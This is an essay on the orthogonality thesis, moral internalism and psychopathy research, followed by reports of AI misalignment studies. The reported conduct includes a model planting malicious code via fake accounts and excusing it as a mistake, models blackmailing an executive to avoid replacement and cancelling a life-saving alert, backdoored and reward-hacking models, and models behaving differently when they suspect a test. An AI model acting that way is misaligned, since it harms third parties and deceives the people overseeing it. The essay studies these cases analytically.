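A machine that judges every goal by the number of paperclips will keep the goal of making paperclips. But there may be a better standard, one that doesn't depend on what anybody wants. Häggström made an exception for moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. This exception depends on three views:

1. Some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them (moral realism).
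2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which acts these are (the denial of moral scepticism).
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right has some motive to do it (moral internalism).

If all three are true, a superintelligence would discover that killing people for paperclips is wrong, and this discovery would give it a motive to stop. Häggström calls the combination a "Tall Order".

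A machine that cares only about winning at Go could know what a moral code forbids and would still have no interest in obeying it. If moral realism is true, some moral code is correct, and the machine could learn that too. This discovery would move the machine to obey the code only if internalism is also true, meaning that judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it.

### How much internalism promises

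A man tells his friends that people ought to visit their elderly parents. His own mother lives two streets away, but he never visits her, never feels guilty about it and never offers an excuse. His friends may well decide that he didn't mean what he said. Internalists would agree, because they think a sincere moral judgement always brings some motive to act on it. Externalists reply that he may believe what he said and not care.

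Strong internalism holds that every possible agent who judges an act right must have some motivation to do it. Conditional internalism holds this only for agents who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. It allows that a severely depressed woman could know she ought to ring a friend in trouble but be unable to summon any wish to do it. If the condition is psychological normality, the paperclip machine doesn't meet it, so the machine could also know what is right without being moved to do it. Whether the machine counts as practically rational depends on whether rationality requires good goals or only good planning, which the two sides dispute.

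Even if strong internalism is true, a machine that judges an act to be right is guaranteed only some motive to do it, and a stronger desire for paperclips could outweigh that motive. On some weaker versions, the machine has a reason to act, but the reason may have no effect on it.

Dung reports how specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. About 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. They split almost evenly on internalism, with 41 per cent for it and 45 per cent against. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably smaller. The argument needs both views, and most specialists don't seem to hold both, though a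 vote can't settle a question in philosophy.

### A machine that says killing is wrong

Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument and still rejects the conclusion. Strong internalists make a claim about which states of mind count as moral judgements, not a prediction that moral beliefs will cause good behaviour. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies only that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting."

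A wine society might decide that only people who enjoy wine count as tasters. A man who took no pleasure in drinking it would then not be a taster, but he could still name any vineyard from one sip.

A realist can answer that the machine isn't a superintelligence. If strong internalism is true, moral knowledge requires a motive to act on it, so a machine without that motive doesn't know that killing is wrong, and people surpass it in one important field. But the machine would be just as dangerous even if we stopped calling it a superintelligence. To show that nobody could build such a machine, the realist would have to show that without the motive it would also lack some ability it needed.

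The standard objection to strong internalism is the amoralist, someone who can say correctly what morality requires but has no motive to do it. Dung's example is a professor of moral philosophy who gives other people good ethical advice and ignores it himself. Strong internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that amoralists use "ought" in inverted commas, to report what other people call right. Others think they lack full competence with moral words. The professor's problem is not a lack of intelligence on either account.

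### Can psychopaths tell right from wrong?

Philosophers often suggest that psychopaths are real amoralists. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. But psychopaths are amoralists only if they know right from wrong, and some psychologists have doubted that they do.

One reason for doubt came from a test that psychologists designed for children. Even three-year-olds will agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but deny that a teacher's permission would make it fine to pull someone's hair. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychologist James Blair found in a small sample that psychopaths didn't reliably make this distinction. They tended to call both kinds of act wrong, whatever an authority said. This is an odd mistake for people who supposedly have no moral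 sense, and prisoners trying to make a good impression might have given the same answers.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, repeated the test with 109 prisoners who had varying degrees of psychopathy. They used a forced-choice format to discourage strategic answers. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict performance, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong, which is a more cautious claim than saying that they can.

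The most quoted study, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010), compared 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Each man said whether he would do what was proposed in 21 dilemmas about harming people. In seven, the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the other 14, it was personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, with no significant difference between the groups. In a separate stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths, which fits their reputation for blunted emotion.

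The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. A study with only 14 psychopaths could easily miss a moderate difference. In four of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, the psychopaths found it more acceptable by 20 to 40 per cent, but answers varied too much within each group for the difference to be statistically significant. The researchers also asked participants whether they would cause the harm, which isn't quite the same as asking whether it is right. The claim that psychopaths "don't care" rests partly on their crimes, yet the other offenders had committed proportionally more murders and sexual offences, so people without psychopathy evidently also do what they know to be wrong. The psychopaths also don't seem to have been especially intelligent, since the seven whose IQ scores were available averaged about 82.

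Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas like the trolley case and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for about 2.6 per cent of the variation in choices and 1 per cent of the variation in reasoning. The unusual choice was usually to kill one person to save several, which many moral philosophers would defend.

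Psychopathic traits seem to affect what people would do more than what they call acceptable. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports this pattern among 102 students. More recent evidence fits this pattern less well. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment that asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

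Real psychopaths are therefore probably imperfect amoralists, who understand morality slightly less well than other people and care about it much less. No questionnaire could refute a strong internalist, because they can always say that the psychopaths gave the right answers without meaning them. But people can give nearly normal moral answers and still behave very badly, which matters for predicting what a machine will do.

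### Railton's common root

The philosopher Peter Railton draws a more hopeful lesson from psychopathy. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he cites research in which psychopaths showed serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, for themselves as well as for others. They also have trouble keeping to long-term plans. Railton suggests that learning to respond to ethical features of a situation and learning to respond to facts may have a common basis. If so, engineers might be unable to remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without seriously damaging its general ability to solve problems.

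Railton's account begins with babies, who depend on the people around them and so have to learn to predict them. By nine months a baby can tell from someone's behaviour what they are trying to do, and by about sixteen months she can connect means with ends and follow another person's attention. She may start by using her own mind as a model of other minds, but her predictions improve once she can represent other people's wants and beliefs separately from her own. He compares this with how foraging animals map where things are in relation to each other as well as to themselves. Babies also watch how people treat third parties, and this affects whom they imitate. By three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

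Railton also thinks that clever, manipulative people, who can do well by exploiting others' trust, couldn't build a community that was good at gaining knowledge. In a trust game, one player can hand money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to give back. The second player profits most from a single game by keeping everything, but if everybody did that, people would stop handing money over. Railton writes that this selfish strategy is not the norm in any known human community. He also imagines self-driving cars that share what they learn about the road and so become safe drivers sooner than cars that don't.

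If Railton is right, a paperclip machine might be possible in principle but very unlikely in practice. Dung replies, as he does to other critics, that skill at moral reasoning would not give a machine any reason to change a bad goal.

However, people sometimes revise their goals. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This seems too simple, since some hunger strikers starve themselves to death for something they value more. Dung's better answer is that training may set a machine's goals by a process separate from its reasoning, even if human goals don't form that way.

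Dung's reply works well against the idea that a finished machine would reason its way to a better goal, but Railton is describing how a mind acquires its goals in the first place. By ethical sensitivity, Railton means a capacity both to notice what matters and to respond appropriately. If the only training that could produce great general ability also led a system to give weight to other people's interests, no trained system would become a brilliant paperclip machine with a bad goal to protect. Dung writes that critics of the thesis need to show that some abilities require particular final goals, and he thinks Railton doesn't attempt this. The idea that general ability and concern for others come from the same training is closer to such an argument than Dung allows.

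Whether there is a common root is an empirical question. Researchers can't answer it by appealing to internalism, because a definition of moral judgement is not evidence about what a learning process will produce. They can look for evidence by training a capable system to behave badly and checking whether its other abilities get worse.

Railton's account does not fully explain what would motivate a machine to act ethically. He says that a machine wouldn't need human feelings to be ethical, because it could model other people's goals and "accord intrinsic weight" to them when choosing what to do. The research on babies explains why a learner would build the model, but not why it would give the goals any weight. The argument about communities explains this only in part. Machines that relied on each other's honesty might become trustworthy towards each other, but pooling data would not give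 self-driving cars a reason to brake for a fox.

### Scientists, Nazism and moral discovery

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to the orthogonality thesis on historical grounds. He argues that anyone who accepts a practical version of the thesis can't regard "education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". Some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but he thinks most of them were second-rate scholars who resented their better colleagues. He finds few exceptions among great scientists, such as the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan. He admits that a machine could master moral philosophy and never use it to question its goal of making paperclips, but denies that this is obvious.

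Dung accepts that intelligence probably helped these scientists to see what was wrong with Nazism, but answers that the paperclip machine could see it too and still keep its goal. The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Many of the leading scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the Nazis had driven them from their posts, so they needed no special insight to oppose the regime. They were also all human beings who already cared about other people. Education can improve people like that by showing them who is suffering and what would help, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

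Aaronson has since grown more worried about AI, though not necessarily because of this argument. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares and should update his views. He was then about to debate the orthogonality thesis with Soares.

Other realists think that a very intelligent machine would discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones. One writer on an online forum defends this view by pointing out that a machine would need calculus to take over the world, and that nobody expects a generally intelligent machine to fail to learn it. Evolution shaped human minds for survival and reproduction, yet people have worked out by reasoning that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. On this view, a far better reasoner would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The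 writer thinks moral realism is about 85 per cent likely to be true, but still gives the orthogonality thesis about even odds.

The comparison with mathematics is the weak part. A machine that gets its calculus wrong will miss its targets, which will help it find the mistake, but wrongly valuing paperclips causes no such failure, because the machine's factories run just as well. Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays makes no factual mistake either. A critic in the same discussion compared the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a fully coherent outlook. On this picture, reasoning moves a thinker towards the nearest centre, and only some starting points lead to the true one. The realist can answer that reasoning sometimes gives people new moral insight, beyond making their existing beliefs more coherent. Perhaps it does, but the people who report such insights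 started out with human concerns, so their experience is a poor guide to what a machine without those concerns would find.

### What people expect of a clever machine

Many people suspect that a highly intelligent machine would also be morally good. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine experiments with about 3,900 people in Britain. In one, participants read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, whose intelligence suddenly rose from very low to superhuman. The instructions defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI had, which is close to how Bostrom uses the word. Participants rated Tom or OmegaAI on seven-point scales before and after the change.

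Participants' ratings of moral competence, which included knowing moral norms and predicting good and bad outcomes, rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI. This is a reasonable inference, since a more capable agent should be better at prediction. But ratings of moral motivation, such as concern to avoid harm, also rose, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.8 for OmegaAI. Participants trusted the improved machine more, but their trust in Tom didn't rise significantly. In another experiment, people expected greater intelligence to make the man and the machine both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

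Some of this increase may be sensible. A system with very low intelligence can hardly care about avoiding harm if it has no idea what harm is, so participants may have been comparing a machine that could care with one that couldn't. Myers and Everett also note that today's more capable models tend to match human moral intuitions better, which they attribute largely to deliberate safety training. People who infer good motives from intelligence may therefore be right about current products for the wrong reason, and would be wrong if a company left out the training. The experiments may help explain why so many people find the paperclip machine absurd, but they are evidence about what people find plausible and can't show whether a superintelligence would be moral.

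### If the moral truth is bad for people

Even if a superintelligence discovered the moral truth and acted on it, people would be safe only if that truth favoured keeping them alive. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which the correct morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only the total of pleasure minus suffering matters. A moral superintelligence would then have a strong reason to convert as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would use their atoms to make hedonium.

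Some realists accept this consequence. Dung writes that if humanity's extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it, and the forum defence makes much the same claim. This position is consistent, but it means the argument cannot assure people who worry about the paperclip machine that they and their children would survive. They want that assurance even if the machine would have excellent reasons for killing them.

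Häggström concludes that the possibility of a moral superintelligence should lower estimates of the danger, but not to zero. For example, someone who would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, but who gives a 20 per cent chance to the view that any superintelligence would discover a morality friendly to humans and obey it, would lower the estimate to 0.8 × 10 = 8 per cent.

Bostrom suggests a compromise in case hedonistic utilitarianism is true and people can still choose the machine's values. They could let the machine turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but keep the Milky Way for themselves, which would leave about a hundred billion other galaxies for pleasure. A machine that acted strictly on the moral truth would reject this compromise, because converting the Milky Way too would produce more pleasure.

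## What trained models show about knowing and acting

Philosophers argue over whether an amoralist could exist, but researchers can ask a trained model whether an act is harmful and then check whether the model does it. The most detailed study of this kind began by accident.

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well AI models could attack computer networks. Each model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.

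In the worst case, Mythos 5 couldn't get the flag by permitted means, so it looked for software that the target network might download. It chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, submitted a change with malicious code hidden in it, and used fake accounts to press him to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them and tried to add the malicious code again. Nobody accepted the change, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

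During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was deceiving as simulated "personas" in the exercise. If it believed this, it didn't knowingly attack or harm anyone.

### Asking the model and watching it

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation at the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A model working on a long task periodically summarises its progress and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed the wording that described people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was on the real internet.

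Starting from each version of the summary, the researchers either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. A separate program made up the responses to the model's commands, so the model couldn't hurt anyone. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

After about four statements had been added to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 statements in the summary, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs where it prepared a harmful action as well as those where it attempted one. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

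If ignorance had caused the attacks, they should have become rarer as the model's answers improved. The 16 statements had already given the model information about the maintainer, and the ban added an instruction. The ban's effect is therefore evidence that the model was obedient, but not that it cared about the maintainer.

Perhaps the model had the knowledge but didn't use it while working, as a driver who is late may not think about the school he is passing. A reminder would slow most drivers down, but Mythos 5 carried on despite the reminders in the summary it was working from.

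But Mythos 5 doesn't quite fit the description of the indifferent robot that sedated the child, because it made excuses. It inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the testers because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of bad argument like this one, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models from the same company did, so a lack of ability can't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured reasoning that allowed the model to finish its task.

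A machine wholly indifferent to harm would need excuses only if someone was checking its reasoning. The excuses may mean that Mythos 5 gave some weight to harm to a real person, though not enough to change its plan. But the models' reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. A model's written reasoning may also misrepresent what produces its behaviour.

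When a model does consider harm, the timing seems to matter. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models that the researchers compared in the replay often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their conduct.

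Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 invented cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
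| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table have different explanations. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more skilful model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might have attacked. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it reached the limit on its reasoning length in 153 of its 200 runs.

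Claude models released after Mythos 5 behaved far better, but it isn't clear why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its makers intend. The newer models did so much more often.

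Models can also suspect that the people and systems around them are fake, which may make them behave worse. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its commands were made up. This was true, so the 32 per cent figure may exaggerate what it would do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks still went beyond its instructions. They also point out that models sometimes draw this conclusion when it is false, as Mythos 5 did in July. A model that harms people only when it thinks they are fake could therefore harm real people by mistake. OpenAI found signs of such suspicion in 0.76 per cent of its own staff's ordinary use of one model.

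### Other comparisons of words and choices

Studies in less dramatic settings also find that models' stated values do not reliably predict their choices. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen, Clark and Mitra asked language models how far they agreed with 56 human values, such as equality and obedience, in 12 countries and on 11 social topics. For each combination, the models then chose between an action that fit the value and one that went against it, from a total of 14,784 actions. The choices often did not match the stated values, and the size of the gap varied with the model and the situation.

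Those models only chose between descriptions of actions, and a person answering the same questionnaire would also be inconsistent. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) found in *Alignment Revisited* that a minor change in a prompt's format could often reverse a model's choice between two principles. Some of the gap may therefore come from unstable answers rather than a settled preference that the model misreports.

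In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) had each of 16 models run a fictional company's email system. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and several other companies' models did so in about 80 per cent. The models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before they went ahead. Instructions against such behaviour made it less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

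The researchers designed the story to leave the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these percentages don't predict how often an office assistant will blackmail anyone. Suspicion of a test made a large difference here too. Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested.

Anthropic (2026) also describes a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who helped to maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code written by an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his mind. To do that, it had to know that people care about their reputations. It used its knowledge of human values to put pressure on him, just as the robot used such knowledge to hide what it had done to the child.

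### From bad code to bad advice

All these models learned their conduct through long training whose details are mostly secret, so the causes of that conduct are hard to identify. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned a finished model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training it a little further on a narrow set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples said nothing about ethics, politics or the treatment of people.

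When the researchers then asked about other things, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice to a bored user, or named Nazi leaders as ideal dinner guests. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports rates of up to 50 per cent in some models.

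In one control condition, a copy of the model trained on the same requests with secure code gave essentially no misaligned answers, so fine-tuning on code wasn't the cause. Another copy trained on the insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. That copy didn't become misaligned either, although it had learned to write the same code. The misalignment seems to have come from training on examples in which the assistant deceived the user.

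Another copy, trained on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, became much more willing to help users do harm but rarely volunteered anything malicious. The model trained on insecure code volunteered malicious answers more often but still refused most harmful requests. This suggests that willingness to help with harm and a tendency to volunteer malice are at least partly separate in these models.

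The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. This model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time when the marker was present, and almost never without it. Anyone who tested the model without knowing about the marker would have thought it harmless.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, their model learned to pass tests by cheating instead of writing working programs. It then became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. On this evidence, by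 rewarding its booking assistant for lying about quiet rooms, the hotel chain might also have made it untrustworthy about a guest's medicine.

### One notion of good and bad?

A network processes text as long lists of numbers, and certain patterns in those numbers correspond to recognisable ideas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found one pattern that became more active after a model was trained on bad examples. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active on the words of morally dubious characters. When the researchers strengthened it, a normal model gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it, a misaligned model became less misaligned.

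Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They took the average difference between a model's internal numbers when it gave bad answers and when it gave good ones. They then removed that difference from another copy that had learned to misbehave through training on a different subject, and that copy behaved much better too. Training on bad medical advice and training on reckless financial advice had apparently changed the same thing inside the model.

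These findings are evidence against the view that an engineer can adjust a model's goals and abilities separately. The training examples concerned only code, yet the model's attitudes to power, honesty and human life also changed. The model behaved as if it had learned from human writing what sort of character deceives people and then played that character everywhere. Mitchell and Heylighen would expect values to be linked in this way in a mind that learned from people.

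However, the experiment mostly supports Bostrom's thesis. After brief further training, the same network could hold conversations and write code in the service of much worse values. Its values changed together, but nothing kept them good. With the hidden marker, one network could even switch between the two sets of values.

Training can also break the links between a model's values, so that it behaves badly in one area and not in others, but this takes extra work. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice while penalising any change in its answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad answers only about medicine. Without the penalty, training made the model bad in general, which produced the bad medical advice more efficiently and was more stable. The extra work has little bearing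 on which minds could exist, but it matters a good deal for which ones engineers will build, because a company that trains one bad habit into a model may get others it never wanted.

### Whether bad values cost a model its abilities

If Railton is right that ethical sensitivity and general ability have a common source, a model that learns to behave badly should get worse at other things. Fine-tuning on any narrow subject can weaken some of a model's skills, so a fair test would compare the badly behaved model with a copy that had the same amount of training on harmless examples, using the same exams in mathematics, science and programming.

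Researchers who score answers for misalignment usually also score them for coherence, which gives less direct evidence on the question. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and that about 99 per cent of their answers were coherent. An open model fine-tuned on insecure code was less misaligned, but only 67 per cent of its answers were coherent. That incoherence apparently came from the code, for instance when a model answered an ordinary question with code, rather than from the damage Railton predicts.

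Coherence is a low standard, since a model could score several points lower on a hard mathematics exam and still give coherent answers. But serious damage of the sort Railton has in mind would probably show. It would also be hard to repair quickly, yet the OpenAI researchers restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples.

The institute's study gives no sign of such damage either. Railton pointed to the poor planning and impulse control of psychopaths, but in July Mythos 5 pursued one plan through many steps, kept up several false identities and adapted when people objected. Järviniemi and colleagues observe that attack rates rose with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.6 Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 then departed from this pattern, if their good behaviour was genuine. These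 comparisons can't isolate the effect of values, because the models differ in many other ways, but they don't suggest that misconduct makes a model incompetent.

Railton has two good replies. The first is that nobody has removed these models' ethical sensitivity. A model can't reliably give bad medical advice unless it can tell bad advice from good, and fine-tuning may only have changed how it uses that knowledge. His prediction would then be about a system that couldn't recognise harm at all, which might well be less capable because it would predict people badly. But this version of the claim is about knowledge, so even if it is true, a machine could still recognise harm and cause it.

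The other reply concerns how the ability arose. These models all learned from human writing, including the values in it, before they acquired their bad conduct. The experiments show that ability survives a change of values, but an experiment on a finished model can't show whether that ability could have developed without decent values in the first place.

### Would a language model propose something atrocious?

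Heylighen argues that language models choose plausible steps, so one would never suggest feeding people into a paperclip factory. Since unethical steps are improbable in what people write, he expects that a model "will simply not make them".

The attack on the maintainer contradicts that prediction, but only partly contradicts the explanation. Hacking is a plausible next step in a hacking challenge, and a model that had just spent hours looking for weaknesses might naturally go on to attack one more target, whoever that target was. If so, plausibility did guide Mythos 5, but towards harm. Selecting for plausibility gives decent results only where the context would lead a reader to expect decent behavior.

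Lynch and colleagues also tested a scenario closer to turning people into paperclips. The executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. A majority of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. The researchers called the set-up extremely contrived, and a defender of Heylighen could say that it read like a thriller, in which a machine might plausibly let a man die. That may well explain the result. But if a machine behaves like a villain whenever its situation resembles a thriller, it is more dangerous the more often real situations resemble one.

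The effects of further training weaken Heylighen's claim more. He expects that forcing a model to pursue a single measure of success would make it less creative and less intelligent. The model trained on 6,000 quietly dishonest examples of insecure code, rather than on a single measure, sometimes recommended atrocities unprompted. The evidence suggests that the values a model absorbs from text shape its ordinary answers, but that a modest amount of training can overturn them.

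### How human such motives are

The models in these studies went wrong in recognisable ways. Mythos 5 apparently acted to finish its assignment, the models that used blackmail acted to avoid replacement, and the model trained on insecure code talked like a villain. None of them pursued a goal as strange as making paperclips. In an essay he wrote about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book shortly before joining Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that in earlier incidents, models that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so to complete a task, to serve a familiar aim such as being helpful, or because they had taken on a human-like persona. A drive to survive or gain power for its own sake might explain some cases.

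He thinks this is because later training is more likely to build a language model's motives out of concepts it already has, such as honesty and harm. The work on emergent misalignment supports him, since the pattern OpenAI's researchers found was one the model had already learned from text about people.

Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about alignment count bad incidents as evidence that it is hard, but don't count the far more numerous cases of good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. The complaint is fair and applies to the studies described here, most of which set out to find misconduct. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the situations that matter most, in which a system could succeed in taking power, haven't arisen yet.

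Even so, he finds it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look very strange to anyone who fully understood them. He gets a "fairly creepy" impression of an alien mind from some of the reasoning models have written in tests for scheming. A strange system can still be reliable. Image-recognition programs can make mistakes no human would, for example when somebody alters an image in a way people barely notice, yet they sort ordinary photographs well enough to be useful.

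Writers also disagree about whether language models have motives or values at all. Heylighen denies that they have goals of their own, and Carlsmith speaks of their motives only "to the extent" that the word suits them. The models' choices are sensitive to wording, which gives sceptics some support, because a person whose principles changed with the layout of a questionnaire wouldn't seem to have principles. But Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 runs of the replay, despite everything the researchers had told it. A tendency that stable can hurt people whether or not it counts as a value.

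Carlsmith argues that a machine can be safe without wanting what people want. If a very powerful machine pursued long-term aims, even a small flaw in those aims could be disastrous, so he would rather build systems that follow instructions and reject dangerous options. Their motives could be somewhat strange, as long as they refused in every dangerous situation they actually met. He accepts that a machine with other aims might look for a harmful method that its scruples didn't quite forbid, and that strange motives make this harder to predict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such systems when they are smarter than humans, though he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares about whether it would work.

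By his standard, the three attacks that Mythos 5 made after an explicit ban may be more troubling than the 25 it made without one. The ban was in the model's own summary of its work. A company would normally put a ban in the instructions that the model receives at the start, where it might carry more weight. In one of the three runs, the model noticed that its summary contradicted itself, reasoned about the contradiction, and then considered how to disguise the malicious code.
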